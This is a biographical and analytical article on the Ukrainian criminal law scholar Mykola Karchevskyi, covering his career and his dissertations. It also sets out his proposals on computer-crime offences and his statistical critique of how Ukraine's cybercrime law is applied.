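# Mykola Karchevskyi, Ukrainian scholar of criminal law and cybercrime

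## Education, degrees and academic posts

Mykola Vitaliiovych Karchevskyi is a Ukrainian professor of criminal law. He has worked on computer crime since the late 1990s and more recently has written on how the law should treat artificial intelligence. His name is written Карчевський М. В. in Ukrainian. Russian-language papers use Карчевский Н. В., based on the Russian form of his first name, so a search under one spelling misses part of his work.

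Ukraine's Criminal Code of 2001 was the country's first to have a separate chapter on computer crime, and within two years Karchevskyi had written a dissertation on the chapter's opening article, which covers hacking. He later turned to court and prosecution statistics, including how the computer-crime articles are applied. In Karchevskyi (2022), *Основні тенденції протидії злочинності в Україні (2013-2021)*, a conference paper on trends in fighting crime, he describes writing scripts in the programming language R to download, clean and chart the official reports. He put the scripts online so that others could rerun them. In Karchevskyi (2022), *Протидія злочинності в Україні у форматі Data Science*, he presents this work as one of the first attempts to put Ukrainian crime statistics into reproducible form.

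Most of the evidence for his career comes from title pages and author notes, which are good evidence that he held a post on a given date but not of when he took it up or left it.

### The degrees and some terms

Ukraine inherited two successive research degrees from the Soviet system. The first, Candidate of legal sciences, requires a dissertation and is roughly equivalent to a PhD. The second, Doctor of legal sciences, requires another, larger dissertation, usually defended in mid-career. HSE University in Moscow, in a note on the staff page *Sergey Rastoropov*, places the Candidate's degree at level 8 of the international classification of education, the same level as a PhD, and treats the Doctor's degree as a second advanced qualification. The note is about Russia, but Russia inherited the same two degrees from the Soviet system. In Ukraine, "professor" is both a job in a university department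 and an academic title that the state confers, and a person can have either without the other.

The main sources for the first half of Karchevskyi's career are the printed summaries (*avtoreferaty*) of his two dissertations. Scholars send out such a summary about a month before they defend a dissertation. It gives the planned date of the defence, the names of the supervisor and the "official opponents" (the senior scholars who examine the work), and the points the scholar considers new. The dates in Karchevskyi's summaries are therefore plans, and a state body still had to confirm the dissertation council's vote, so the formal award of each degree may have come some months later.

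Both of his dissertations are about Chapter XVI of the Criminal Code (Articles 361 to 363-1). The offences in it include unauthorised interference with computers and networks (Article 361), the sale or distribution of restricted information held on computers (Article 361-2), misuse of data by people who have a right of access to it (Article 362), and mass mailings, or spam (Article 363-1). When Karchevskyi began studying the chapter, it was new and Ukrainian courts had few earlier cases to guide them.

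Ukrainian lawyers identify an "object" for every offence, meaning the set of social relations that the prohibition protects. If someone steals a bicycle, the object of the theft is property relations, and the bicycle is only the item through which the thief damages them. Karchevskyi reviewed other scholars' definitions in his first dissertation and kept this one as the best founded and most widely applicable. A "generic" object is common to a whole chapter of the Code, while a "direct" object belongs to a single offence. Since the Code groups offences by generic object, an argument about the object of hacking is also an argument about where hacking belongs in the Code and what kind of harm makes it criminal. The object is much harder to identify for a deleted file than for a stolen bicycle, because the file's owner may still have the disk and perhaps a copy.

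The other term is "social danger", the harmfulness to society that an act must have before the legislature may make it a crime. It also matters in individual cases, because under Article 11 of the Code an act that fits the wording of an offence is not an offence if it is too trivial to endanger anyone. In much of his later criticism of Chapter XVI, Karchevskyi argues that its articles cover too many such acts.

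### Candidate of legal sciences, 2003

Neither summary mentions his first law degree or the school that awarded it. The earliest dated record of his scholarly work is a 1999 conference in Luhansk on improving legislation in light of crime forecasts. The summary of his dissertation on criminal liability for unlawful interference with computers, *Кримінальна відповідальність за незаконне втручання в роботу електронно-обчислювальних машин (комп’ютерів)* (Karchevskyi, 2003), also lists conferences in Donetsk in 2000 and Luhansk in 2002. By 2003 he had also published a monograph on the topic and five journal articles.

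He wrote the dissertation at the department of criminal law and criminology of the Luhansk Academy of Internal Affairs, a training institution of the Interior Ministry. The topic matched the research priorities that the ministry had set for its schools in May 2001. His supervisor was Liudmyla Kryvochenko, acting head of the criminal law department at the Yaroslav the Wise National Law Academy in Kharkiv. The defence was scheduled there for 14 March 2003. The opponents were Volodymyr Holina, head of the Kharkiv academy's department of criminology, and Oleksandr Kostenko of the Koretsky Institute of State and Law in Kyiv.

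Karchevskyi describes the work as the first dissertation in Ukraine on unlawful interference under the new Code. The dissertation format requires such a claim, but this one is plausible because the Code was less than two years old. The text was 175 pages with the bibliography, short by later standards, and ended with a proposed new wording for Article 361.

### Doctor of legal sciences, 2013

Karchevskyi's second dissertation widened the subject from one article to the protection of information security by criminal law as a whole. According to its summary, *Кримінально-правова охорона інформаційної безпеки України* (Karchevskyi, 2013), the academic council in Luhansk approved the topic on 30 October 2006, by which time the academy had become the Luhansk State University of Internal Affairs. The defence was scheduled for 24 April 2013 at the National Academy of Internal Affairs in Kyiv.

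According to the summary, he did the work at the Kyiv academy, but he kept close ties to Luhansk. His consultant (the counterpart of a supervisor at this level) was Borys Rozovskyi, a professor at the Volodymyr Dahl East Ukrainian National University, which was also in Luhansk at the time. In 2012, the Luhansk university's press published the 528-page monograph on which the doctorate is based. That year he presented his results in Kharkiv to a joint meeting that included the academic council of the Institute for the Study of Crime Problems, where he later held a research post.

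Kostenko, who had examined the first dissertation ten years earlier, was again one of the opponents. The others were Volodymyr Osadchyi of the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute and Anatolii Muzyka of Chernivtsi University. Muzyka knew the subject of computer crime well, and Karchevskyi names him among its earlier researchers.

Karchevskyi certainly received both degrees. In the 2013 summary he refers to his Candidate's dissertation as finished work whose results he does not resubmit, and by 2022 he was signing papers as Doctor of legal sciences and professor. The exact dates of the degrees and the year he received the title of professor are undocumented. His jobs in Luhansk between the two defences are also unclear. The approval of his topic there in 2006 suggests but does not prove that he was on the staff.

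### What the police, parliament and students got from the research

In the section on practical value that Ukrainian dissertations must include, Karchevskyi lists specific uses of his research. He built an electronic reference system on crimes involving information technology and a database of court decisions called "Cybercrime. Judicial practice". The Interior Ministry's cybercrime department adopted both for in-service training, according to a certificate dated 1 November 2012. He also used the research to create a course on crimes involving computer technology for the master's programme in Luhansk, documented by certificates dated October to December 2010.

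He also cites a December 2011 certificate from the staff of the National Security and Defence Council and three letters, written between 2009 and 2012, from the parliamentary committee that handles law-enforcement legislation.

Certificates of this kind, signed by the institution that receives the work, are routinely attached to Ukrainian dissertations. They are fair evidence that the police accepted the two tools, but they don't show how many officers opened the database or whether it improved any investigation. The letters from parliament are weaker evidence still, because a committee can acknowledge a scholar's proposals without adopting any of them. The evidence is strongest for the course, which the university was already teaching by 2013.

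The database also matters because a collection of judgments lets its maker see what people accused of computer crime actually did. Karchevskyi's later criticism of the courts starts from reading such cases.

### First vice-rector of a university on the move

The Luhansk school dates from 1993. The regional administration's page *Luhansk State University of Internal Affairs named after EA Didorenko* describes its growth from a college into a university that trains police officers, investigators and civilian lawyers. At the time of Karchevskyi's first dissertation, it was an academy named after the tenth anniversary of Ukrainian independence. It was a university by 2006, and in 2007, after the death of its first rector, Eduard Didorenko, the government gave it his name.

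Russian-backed forces took the city of Luhansk in 2014. The regional administration's page and Ukraine's Ministry of Education and Science both list the university at the same address in Sievierodonetsk, a city in the part of the region that Ukraine still held. Russian forces captured Sievierodonetsk in June 2022. The 2022 article on crime data, published in the university's journal, lists Karchevskyi's location as Ivano-Frankivsk, in western Ukraine. The university later had premises in Kropyvnytskyi, in central Ukraine, where staff of the parliamentary human rights commissioner visited two of its educational centres on 20 March 2025, according to the commissioner's report *Звіт за результатами моніторингового візиту до освітніх центрів «Донбас-Україна» і «Крим-Україна»* (2025). Karchevskyi had left the university by then.

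He was the university's first vice-rector, the rector's senior deputy, by about 2020; his starting date is undocumented, and the year comes from a publication. An undated news item from Ukraine's Interior Ministry, *Representatives of LDUVS named after E.O. Didorenko prepared a report*, gives him that title and reports that he and a third-year cadet, Olena Arlanova, had written a paper on how to find out whether a law works. The paper went to the working group that was drafting a new Criminal Code under the Legal Reform Commission, an advisory body to the president. It appeared in Viunyk, Karchevskyi and Arlanova (2020), *Кримінально-правове регулювання в Україні*, a volume of analytical materials that the European Union Advisory Mission in Ukraine supported. His use of statistics to judge criminal law thus predates the full-scale invasion.

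The conference paper of November 2022 still lists him as first vice-rector. Karchevskyi (2023), *Протидія злочинності в Україні (2013-2022)*, a paper for a conference on 17 March 2023, lists him only as a professor in the Luhansk university's department of criminal-law disciplines. He most likely gave up the administrative post that winter and stayed on to teach, though scholars sometimes leave an office out of a byline.

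### Lviv, Kharkiv and CrimeDataLab

Between March 2023 and spring 2024, he moved to another Interior Ministry institution, Lviv State University of Internal Affairs. The author note in Karchevskyi (2024), *Основні проблеми кримінально-правової охорони інформаційної безпеки в Україні*, an article on the main problems in protecting information security by criminal law, lists him as a professor in the university's department of criminal law and criminology. Karchevskyi (2024), *Протидія злочинності в умовах війни*, published in the university's journal, gives the same details.

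Alongside his university posts, Karchevskyi has been affiliated with the Stashis institute in Kharkiv, a crime research institute of the National Academy of Legal Sciences where he had presented his doctoral results in 2012. He was chief researcher in its department of criminal-law problems by November 2022 and still held the position in 2024. Karchevskyi, Volodymyr Borysov and Mykhailo Shepitko edited the institute's 2023 monograph on international standards and national policy in protecting information security. He also belonged to a team, funded by the National Research Foundation of Ukraine, that studied prosecutions for glorifying Russian aggression.

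Karchevskyi has spent most of his documented career in or around the Luhansk, Kyiv and Lviv schools of the ministry that runs the police. When he writes that investigators and courts spend their effort on the easiest cases, he is criticising a system whose officers he has helped to train. His background gives him access and practical knowledge. It doesn't make his figures right, but anyone can check them against the public reports he takes them from.

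Karchevskyi's academic posts after 2024 are less certain. He signed *Відкриті дані щодо протидії злочинності в Україні порушують багато запитань*, a paper on the crime statistics for 2024, with the name of CrimeDataLab and mentioned no university. The signature doesn't show whether he kept both his posts, in Lviv and in Kharkiv, or left either of them. *Digital innovation in crime prevention. How the Ukrainian startup Crimedatalab works* (Tkach, 2025) presents CrimeDataLab as a startup. CrimeDataLab describes itself as an open-data platform that combines reports from the Prosecutor General's Office and the State Judicial Administration, with comparisons that now run from 2013 to 2025.

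## When should damage to data be a crime? The dissertations of 2003 and 2013

When the Criminal Code of 2001 took effect, Article 361 punished anyone who distorted or destroyed computer information, or the device holding it, by unlawfully interfering with a computer. It also punished spreading a computer virus. In his first dissertation, Karchevskyi tried to work out what the victim of such an act loses. In his second, he asked how much harm an act must do before the state should prosecute.

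### Data as property

In 2003 Karchevskyi classed unlawful interference as a violation of ownership. He argued that information is immaterial and enters people's dealings only through a material carrier such as a disk. The owner needs both the disk and the ability to get the information out of it, and an attacker can take away that ability while leaving the disk in working order. He therefore separated the offence from ordinary damage to property under Article 194, which protects rights over things.

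Karchevskyi based his definition of computer information on the features that lawyers look for in stolen or damaged property: a physical form, an economic value and an owner other than the offender. He defined it as knowledge about the world and its processes that has an owner and a price, and whose integrity, confidentiality and availability people secure with computer technology. The price requirement is hard to apply to data such as family photographs, which have an owner but no obvious price. He kept the requirement in 2013.

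The Code named the carrier and the virus as targets of the crime alongside the information itself. Karchevskyi wanted to drop both. The carrier is already part of what makes something computer information, and a person who destroys the carrier destroys the information on it, so a separate mention adds nothing. The term "virus" had no settled definition, and a virus is only one kind of program for breaking into computers and damaging data, so he proposed a wider category of malicious software and hardware. His redraft of Article 361 was not quite consistent, because he removed carriers from the clause on interference but left them in the clause on malicious tools.

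Under that redraft, distorting or destroying data was enough to complete the crime of interference. Harm beyond the data, such as danger to life, weakened defence or a halted industrial process, raised the penalty to between five and eight years in prison. Ten years later he made further harm a condition of the crime itself.

### Information security and the danger of an attack

Karchevskyi set out the new position in his 2012 monograph and his doctoral dissertation. V. M. Burdin and P. S. Berzin reviewed the monograph in Ukrainian law journals the same year. Burdin called it a new look at the problem in the title of the review.

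Engineers usually mean by information security the protection of data against loss, alteration and unauthorised access. Karchevskyi used the term for something much broader, the system of social relations that lets citizens, society and the state meet their need for information. A person is secure in this sense if he or she can get information that is complete, reliable and sufficient for making effective decisions. The system has three parts:

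- forming information resources, which includes what the media publish;
- access to those resources, covering both the right to obtain information and the duty to keep some of it secret;
- the working of the technology through which people create and reach information.

Karchevskyi (2015), in *Основные направления обеспечения уголовно-правовой охраны информационной безопасности*, an article in Russian, argued that these form a single system. He reasoned that access is pointless if nobody has created anything worth reading and inefficient without technology, and that technology matters to society only as a means to the other two. In his 2024 article on information security, he added that law regulates relations between people, so it can't regulate a "state of protection", which is how many other scholars define information security.

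The most important claim in Karchevskyi's doctoral dissertation is that the danger of an attack on information depends on the activity it disrupts. Interfering with a neighbourhood's traffic lights may look technically similar to interfering with a nuclear power station's radiation safety system, and the Code put both under the same heading. He thought the law should separate them by what depended on the computers.

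### Ranking every offence by its penalty

Offences involving information sit in most chapters of the Code, and their penalties differ in kind as well as size, which makes them hard to compare. The most common yardstick was the median of the penalty range. Karchevskyi considered it too limited and devised what he called the contextual legislative assessment of social danger. It works as follows:

1. Assume that the legislature expresses its view of an offence's danger in the penalty it sets.
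2. Compare the kinds and amounts of punishment that a court may impose for each offence in the Code.
3. Sort all the offences by severity.
4. Find the place of the offence under study. This place is its contextual assessment.
5. Compare that place with the features that make the act more or less dangerous, and look for mismatches.

He found several, including the penalties for disclosing medical secrets (Article 145) and for the aggravated form of violating the secrecy of correspondence (Article 163). He also found that the legislature had no good reason to raise the penalties for unauthorised access when the offender used information technology. But he judged the offences that protect people's right to obtain information to be consistent.

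In *Возможности применения метода контекстной законодательной оценки общественной опасности преступления* (2012), Karchevskyi recommended the method for drafting laws and for comparing the laws of different countries. It helps catch inconsistencies because a drafter can see which existing crimes an offence would rank beside under a proposed penalty. However, it can't show which of two mismatched penalties is wrong. Karchevskyi also justified the method partly by citing scholars who complain that the legislature sets penalties subjectively, but a ranking based on subjective penalties has the same faults.

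### The case files and the police survey

To see how the law worked, Karchevskyi studied 270 criminal cases that investigators and courts handled between 2005 and 2011. The cases fell under Articles 361 to 363-1 and Article 176, on copyright, so the figures for computer crime are based on fewer than 270 cases.

Karchevskyi considered it disputable whether the act was socially dangerous at all in 56.29% of the computer-crime judgments he studied. Courts suspended the sentence in 70.66% of the judgments. If both percentages refer to the same set of judgments, and that set had no more than 270, then it had 167, of which 94 were disputable and 118 ended in a suspended sentence. Of the cases under Article 361, which by then also covered telecommunications networks, 24.24% concerned people who had connected to cable television without permission.

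The cable cases are the most persuasive of these findings because they are far from what most people would call hacking. The 56.29% depends on Karchevskyi's own judgment of each act, and he was testing his own thesis. Another lawyer might well count a cable company's lost fees as real harm. The suspended sentences fit his view that courts were dealing with minor acts, but judges also suspend sentences for first offenders or people who confess. Distinguishing these explanations would require the rate of suspended sentences for comparable crimes in the same years. How he selected the files is undocumented, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

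He also surveyed 320 staff of the Interior Ministry units that deal with cybercrime. Of these, 84.38% agreed with him that the danger of an attack depends on the activity behind it, and 98.13% supported replacing "information" with "computer data", a term from the Convention on Cybercrime that clearly includes programs. Most (81.56%) also agreed that Ukraine's response to spam was weak mainly because of how the offence was worded. Article 363-1 required the messages to disrupt a computer or network, which spam rarely does.

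Police officers know which words cause trouble when they write up a charge and which kinds of conduct they can't fit under any article, so their answers on "computer data" are useful. But a majority of officers can't settle whether an act is dangerous enough to be a crime, and neither could a majority of judges or hacking victims. A survey also can't establish why spam persisted, since many senders were presumably abroad or hard to trace, whatever the article's wording. Respondents may simply have agreed with a proposal that a specialist from their own ministry's schools had put to them.

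### The new Article 361

Karchevskyi concluded that Chapter XVI lacked clear criteria for social danger. The legislature had treated the leak, loss, forgery or blocking of information as dangerous in itself, so trivial acts came before the courts along with serious ones. The old wording also left gaps. If someone wiped a hard disk with a strong electromagnetic pulse while the computer was switched off, there was no "interference in its work" and so no crime under Article 361, however valuable the data.

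The offence in his 2013 draft requires two kinds of harm. The offender must first unlawfully destroy or block computer data, damage their integrity, or disrupt their routing or processing. This must then cause a substantial violation of individuals' rights, freedoms or lawful interests, of state or public interests, or of an organisation's activity. He called this second kind of harm "derivative consequences", and it may be non-material. For financial loss, the draft sets thresholds in non-taxable minimum incomes, a unit Ukrainian law uses for fines and damage.

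| Loss | Threshold, in non-taxable minimum incomes | Part of draft Article 361 |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | 2 | 1 |
| Two or more individuals, combined within one month | 5 | 1 |
| An organisation, including its recovery costs | 15 | 1 |
| State or public interests | 20 | 1 |
| "Significant damage" | 100 | 2 |
| "Grave consequences" | 500 | 3 |

Karchevskyi complained that the existing law treated losses of 120 and 520 minimum incomes alike. Under his draft, an attack that cost a company 60 minimum incomes would fall under part 1, one that cost it 120 under part 2, and one that cost it 520 under part 3, which carried a heavier penalty than part 2. A loss of 10 would normally not be a crime unless the attack also did serious non-material harm.

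Karchevskyi proposed a separate article on telecommunications services to cover illegal cable television hook-ups. They would remain a crime, but with the same requirement of derivative harm. The police could bring a case only if the provider lost at least 15 minimum incomes or suffered some other substantial disruption.

The draft would make prosecutors' work harder in one respect, because Part 1 requires intent for both the tampering and its derivative consequences. A separate article covers people who tamper on purpose but cause those consequences through negligence, and it applies only when the harm reaches 100 minimum incomes. Neither provision would cover someone who deletes a firm's records and carelessly causes it a loss of 60 minimum incomes. That may be the right result for a careless prank, but a defendant who wanted to hurt the firm has an obvious reason to claim carelessness.

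By 2013 Karchevskyi had moved far from his earlier position on malicious software. In 2003 he wanted a broader offence of distributing malicious tools, complete as soon as the offender distributed them. He now proposed that making or spreading such tools should no longer be a crime on its own, and that using them should only aggravate an attack on data.

### Illegal access and the Convention on Cybercrime

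The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which Ukraine ratified in 2005, treats unauthorised access to a computer system as an offence in itself. Karchevskyi acknowledged that illegal access was the only point on which Ukrainian law fell short of the Convention. But he argued that Ukraine had taken on excessive obligations by promising to punish acts that were not socially dangerous, and that it should add new reservations to its ratification law.

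The Convention's approach has good arguments behind it. An intruder who reads a hospital's files violates the patients' privacy even if every record stays intact, and the hospital may not learn for months what the intruder did with the files. If the police must wait for proof of further damage, they may be too late to prevent it. States can also help each other with investigations more easily when they punish the same conduct.

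Mykola Rubashchenko (2023) raises a related objection in *Кримінальні правопорушення проти інформаційної безпеки*, a commentary on the draft of a new Criminal Code. The January 2023 version of that draft punished interference only when it led to the destruction, blocking or similar disruption of data, and it exempted attempts at less serious crimes. An attacker who tried to wipe a database and failed for reasons beyond his control would go unpunished. This objection applies less to Karchevskyi's draft because the Code in force punishes attempts, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the attacker intended the derivative harm.

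He concedes part of the argument in his own draft. The new Article 363-1 punishes anyone who gains access to secret, official or confidential information by overcoming technical, software or organisational protection, without requiring proof of damage to the data or of any derivative consequences. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule that an attack is only as dangerous as what it disrupts, unless breaking through protection counts as sufficient evidence of danger. But it brings his position closer to the Convention, whose Article 2 allows states to limit the offence of illegal access to cases where the intruder infringes security measures.

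The reservations are a weaker answer. Article 4 of the Convention lets a state require serious harm before it punishes interference with data, which is close to what Karchevskyi wanted. But under Article 42 a state makes such a reservation when it signs or ratifies, and Ukraine had done both years earlier. Amending the domestic ratification law would not by itself have changed Ukraine's obligations to the other parties. In 2022 parliament instead made unauthorised interference a crime even when it has no consequences.

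In the 2015 article, Karchevskyi said the Russian, Polish and Swedish codes had the same defect. He inferred from their similar wording that those countries' courts probably had similar problems. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but his case files were all Ukrainian.

### One offence for many secrets

The Code has separate articles on disclosing HIV tests, medical secrets, adoptions, private correspondence, commercial secrets and more. Karchevskyi wanted to replace most of them with two general offences, unlawfully giving access to restricted information and unlawfully obtaining it. He would have removed seven articles (132, 145, 163, 168, 182, 231 and 232) and part of the article on insider information. He would have kept treason, espionage, disclosure of state secrets and a few others as separate offences because he considered them distinctly more dangerous.

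He also wanted to abolish Article 361-2, on selling or distributing restricted information held on computers. He argued that storing a secret electronically does not make it more dangerous to reveal, and that other articles already protected most secrets.

His main reason, which follows from his account of danger, is that the penalty should depend on the damage a disclosure does and not on the kind of secret disclosed. For example, he said in 2024 that revealing a state secret does not always do much more harm than revealing an adoption. In the 2015 article he added a historical argument from Borys Rozovskyi, his doctoral consultant. Early law had separate crimes for stealing a horse and stealing a weapon, which later lawmakers replaced with a general crime of theft. Rozovskyi regarded the recent multiplication of special offences as a return to barbarism. Karchevskyi also expected institutions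 to merge their records into common databases, which one set of rules would suit better than a dozen. The police had already begun to do this with information they once requested by post from clinics and schools.

The merger would shorten the Code and remove odd differences in penalties. It would also add a public-interest exception, since under his draft a disclosure isn't unlawful if a court finds that it was socially necessary. But it would disadvantage people whose injury is hard to prove. If a clinic revealed a patient's HIV test, it could be convicted only if the court agreed that the disclosure had substantially violated the patient's rights, whereas an article written specifically for such disclosures can apply without proof of injury.

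### No new bans on harmful content

Karchevskyi was pessimistic about the media, writing of manipulation, commercialisation and the intellectual decline of society. He accepted that the state needed some restrictions on internet content but opposed new criminal offences in this area. He was answering proposals such as those of the legal scholar N. A. Savinova, who in a 2012 monograph suggested criminalising intentional and negligent "influence on consciousness" and the distribution of media products that demean the state.

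Karchevskyi argued that nobody can define socially harmful information precisely enough for a criminal statute. Legislators would have to use evaluative terms, which invite abuse by those who apply them. He also doubted that such bans could work. He cited a press article saying that checking even a selection of online sources in time would take several times more staff than a state could afford to employ in all its law-enforcement bodies. When Russia launched its register of banned websites in 2012, instructions for getting around it appeared immediately.

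The argument about definitions is the stronger of the two. Determined users can use instructions to evade a block, but the block may still deter everyone else, whereas vague wording is a problem even if enforcement is perfect. Rubashchenko raised a similar concern about the draft new Code, which would punish whoever is responsible for a news outlet's output if they knowingly release false information of public importance. He expected editors to avoid sensitive subjects for fear of prosecution.

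### Does information security need its own chapter?

Karchevskyi proposed renaming Chapter XVI "Crimes in the sphere of information security" and moving the general secrecy offences into it. A very similar plan had already reached parliament as bill No. 9575, introduced on 9 December 2011 and described by Mykola Denysenko (2024) in *Проблеми кримінально-правового забезпечення інформаційної безпеки людини, суспільства, держави*. The bill had the same new chapter title and ten articles with the same numbers and headings as in Karchevskyi's dissertation. His part in drafting it is undocumented, but such a close match can hardly be a coincidence. Unlike his 2013 text, the bill would also have removed the separate offence of disclosing state secrets. Parliament sent it back for revision in September 2012, and its sponsors withdrew it that December.

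Denysenko agrees with Karchevskyi that information relations usually serve some other activity, such as healthcare or business, but he draws the opposite conclusion. If their value comes from those activities, he argues, few crimes have information as their main object, and most should stay in the chapters that protect the activities themselves. Tampering with the voter register, for example, belongs with election offences. By his count, more than 70 offences across eleven chapters could qualify as crimes against information security, and the number will grow as people use computers for more activities. He considers a separate chapter sensible only as part of a complete reform of criminal law. Without such a reform, he would narrow Chapter XVI to technical infrastructure and information held in electronic form.

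This is a serious difficulty for Karchevskyi, because the Code groups crimes by the relations they damage, and he himself held that the importance of information depends on other relations. His best reply is that an attack on information does a distinct kind of harm, by depriving people of what they need to make decisions, and that scattered articles have produced inconsistent penalties. But parliament could correct the inconsistency by coordinating the articles, without moving them.

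Rubashchenko also objects to the heading "information security" in the draft new Code, because the section deals almost entirely with computer data and systems. He suggests "cybersecurity" or something equally specific. Karchevskyi's chapter would have been broader because it included secrecy offences, but it had no article on forming information resources, the part of his own definition that covers propaganda and incitement. Rubashchenko also criticises the new Code's drafters for counting only direct property losses as damage. That criticism does not apply to Karchevskyi's 2013 draft, which covered harm to rights and public interests that cannot be expressed in money as well.

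## How cybercrime law works in practice: his studies since 2022

Karchevskyi's doctoral research used case files to show what kinds of computer crime reached the courts before 2012. He later returned to the question using national statistics. He used the name "primitivization" for the problem that criminal justice deals mostly with the simplest and least dangerous forms of an offence.

### Four thousand proceedings and 126 convictions

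In his 2024 article on information security, Karchevskyi compares official figures from 2013 to 2023. Proceedings recorded under Chapter XVI grew from about 500 to nearly 4,000 a year, while the number of people convicted rose only from 72 to 126. Roughly one person was convicted for every seven proceedings in 2013, and one for every thirty in 2023.

He also found that judges treated computer offenders more leniently than other offenders. Courts imposed a real penalty, rather than releasing the person from punishment, in 50% of computer-crime convictions and 58% of all convictions. His percentages for fines and prison terms appear to be shares of the real penalties, although he presents them as shares of everyone convicted. Together they come to 96%, but only half of those convicted received a real penalty. The last two rows of the table therefore show figures recalculated as shares of the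 real penalties.

| 2013–2023 | Chapter XVI | All offences |
|---|---|---|
| Real penalty, share of convictions | 50% | 58% |
| Fine, share of real penalties | 75% | 39% |
| Prison, share of real penalties | 21% | 36% |
| Fine, share of convictions (recalculated) | about 38% | about 23% |
| Prison, share of convictions (recalculated) | about 11% | about 21% |

On either reading, computer offenders went to prison much less often. Karchevskyi concludes that the figures may show primitivization. He is more confident that the problem he found in the older case files persists, and he says that analyzing published judgments would be enough to reveal it. But the article doesn't report a new sample of judgments.

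The statistics alone are weak evidence for his conclusion. A fine doesn't prove that an act was trivial, and neither did the suspended sentences in the older case files. The comparison with "all offences" is unfair because that category includes murder and robbery. The ratio of convictions to proceedings would also be low if the police couldn't find the hackers.

The reason for the gap between cases and convictions depends on which cases he is counting. He first describes the 4,000 as recorded proceedings, many of which may never have had a suspect, but later in the article he writes of thousands of cases sent to court and about a hundred convictions. If prosecutors did send thousands of cases to court, failure to find the hackers can't explain the gap, and the reason must be what happens to the cases after that.

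### The gravest-charge explanation

Karchevskyi suggests that the gap between the prosecutors' figures and the court statistics may come partly from how judgments are recorded. The State Judicial Administration, which compiles the court statistics, records each judgment under its most serious charge. Suppose someone breaks into a company's accounting system and transfers its money to himself, and the prosecutor charges him with both unauthorised interference and fraud. The prosecutors' reports include both charges. If fraud is the more serious one, the court report shows one conviction for fraud and none for computer crime. He presents this as a hypothesis that needs checking and expects it to explain only part of the gap.

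The official reports would show few convictions under either this explanation or primitivization, but the texts of the judgments could be used to tell the two apart. If the counting rule is responsible, the judgments should show far more people convicted under Chapter XVI than the reports do, most of them also convicted of fraud, theft or extortion. If primitivization is responsible, including people also convicted of those other crimes should raise the total only slightly, and most judgments should describe minor harm.

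The judgments are in Ukraine's Unified State Register of Court Decisions. A researcher could collect every judgment that applies Articles 361 to 363-1 and record the other charges, the loss and the sentence. Counting defendants as well as proceedings would also help. If the police open a separate proceeding for each victim, one fraudster with 200 victims accounts for 200 proceedings. Karchevskyi doesn't discuss this possibility.

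The counting rule also affects the sentencing figures. If courts report the serious hackers as fraudsters, the people left in the Chapter XVI statistics are those whose most serious offence was interfering with a computer, and judges would naturally fine most of them. The 75% figure would then be poor evidence of how courts treat computer crime in general, and Karchevskyi would lose much of his statistical evidence for primitivization. However, the rule can explain the widening of the gap since 2013 only if combined charges became more common, which is plausible given the growth of online fraud but would need evidence.

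### Do computer crimes exist?

If the hypothesis holds, most computer charges accompany a more serious one, and those that stand alone end mainly in fines or release from punishment. Karchevskyi thinks it would then be time to ask whether computer crimes really exist, or whether hacking is just a new way of committing theft, extortion or fraud. He calls the question provocative "only at first glance" and leaves it for separate research.

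The question follows from his earlier view that the danger of an attack depends on the activity it disrupts. If all the danger comes from the stolen money, the law on theft may be enough. But two offences that often occur together can still do different harm. Most burglars also steal, for example, and the break-in is still a separate harm to the householder. Some attacks also involve no theft, such as wiping a hospital's records or shutting down a ministry's website, and a legislature that abolished Chapter XVI would need other articles to cover them.

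Other Ukrainian authors define cybercrime more broadly. Morhunov, Mahdalina and Yunin (2026), in a manual from the Dnipro police university, include certain kinds of fraud, copyright infringement and pornography offences alongside Articles 361 to 363-1. This suits police training because investigators need similar skills for all these offences. But similar investigative methods don't answer Karchevskyi's question, which is what harm justifies a separate prohibition.

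### Law 2149-IX

Parliament moved away from Karchevskyi's position on 24 March 2022, a month into the full-scale invasion, when it passed Law 2149-IX. Until then, unauthorised interference was a crime under Article 361 only if it led to a leak, loss, forgery or blocking of information, or disrupted its processing or routing. Veselovska, Krushynskyi and colleagues (2022), in *Criminal and Legal Countermeasures against Cybercrime in the Conditions of Martial Law*, go through the changes, of which the main ones are:

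- **Part 1** punishes unauthorised interference by itself, whatever follows.
- **Part 3** contains the old basic offence, interference that leads to a leak, loss or similar result, now with a heavier penalty.
- **Part 4** covers interference that creates a danger of grave consequences, such as a technological disaster or mass illness.
- **Part 5** raises the penalty again if someone commits the acts in part 3 or 4 during martial law.
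- **Part 6** exempts people who look for vulnerabilities under an official procedure.

The law had a wartime purpose. *Countering Cybercrime Under Martial Law* (Orlovskyi, Kharytonov and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, against the banking system and the websites of parliament, the government, the Security Service and the Foreign Ministry. Attackers also sent phishing links to soldiers and their families. Some offenders were Ukrainians taking advantage of the country's weakness while the police were overloaded. Under the new part 1, investigators can act against an intruder before he has copied or destroyed anything. The exemption in part 6 lets outside specialists test state systems without risking prosecution.

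Veselovska and colleagues add that losing privacy to an intruder matters more as people keep more of their lives on computers. They point out that Austria, Estonia, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland punish unauthorised access whatever its consequences, in line with the Convention on Cybercrime, though some such laws require the intruder to have overcome security measures.

They note that the number of detected cybercrimes in Ukraine had risen almost 7.5 times in eight years and see this as a sign that the problem is growing. Karchevskyi finds a similar rise in the prosecutors' figures and worries that the cases produce few results. Part of the increase may come from police work, because Ukraine created a specialised cyber police in October 2015, and a new unit tends to find and record more crime.

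Karchevskyi objects that the law may bring even more acts of doubtful danger into the courts. Mykola Khavroniuk, a criminal lawyer whose criticism Veselovska and colleagues report, gives the example of an employee who interferes with a system but harms nobody when he switches on a colleague's computer without permission and reads the news while his own is being repaired.

Article 11 of the Code already excludes trivial acts, but Karchevskyi's older case files suggest that investigators and judges often didn't apply the exclusion. Parliament could have reduced the risk by requiring the intruder to break through some form of protection, as the Convention allows. The employee reading the news would then normally commit no crime, while someone who had stolen a password would.

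Other Ukrainian scholars have focused on part 5. According to Roman Movchan (2022), it applies even if the offender did not exploit wartime conditions, as long as the act took place under martial law and had the required consequences. He concludes that unauthorised television viewing, a minor offence that appears in Karchevskyi's case files, now falls under one of the most serious parts of the article. He also considers the penalties in most other parts unjustifiably severe.

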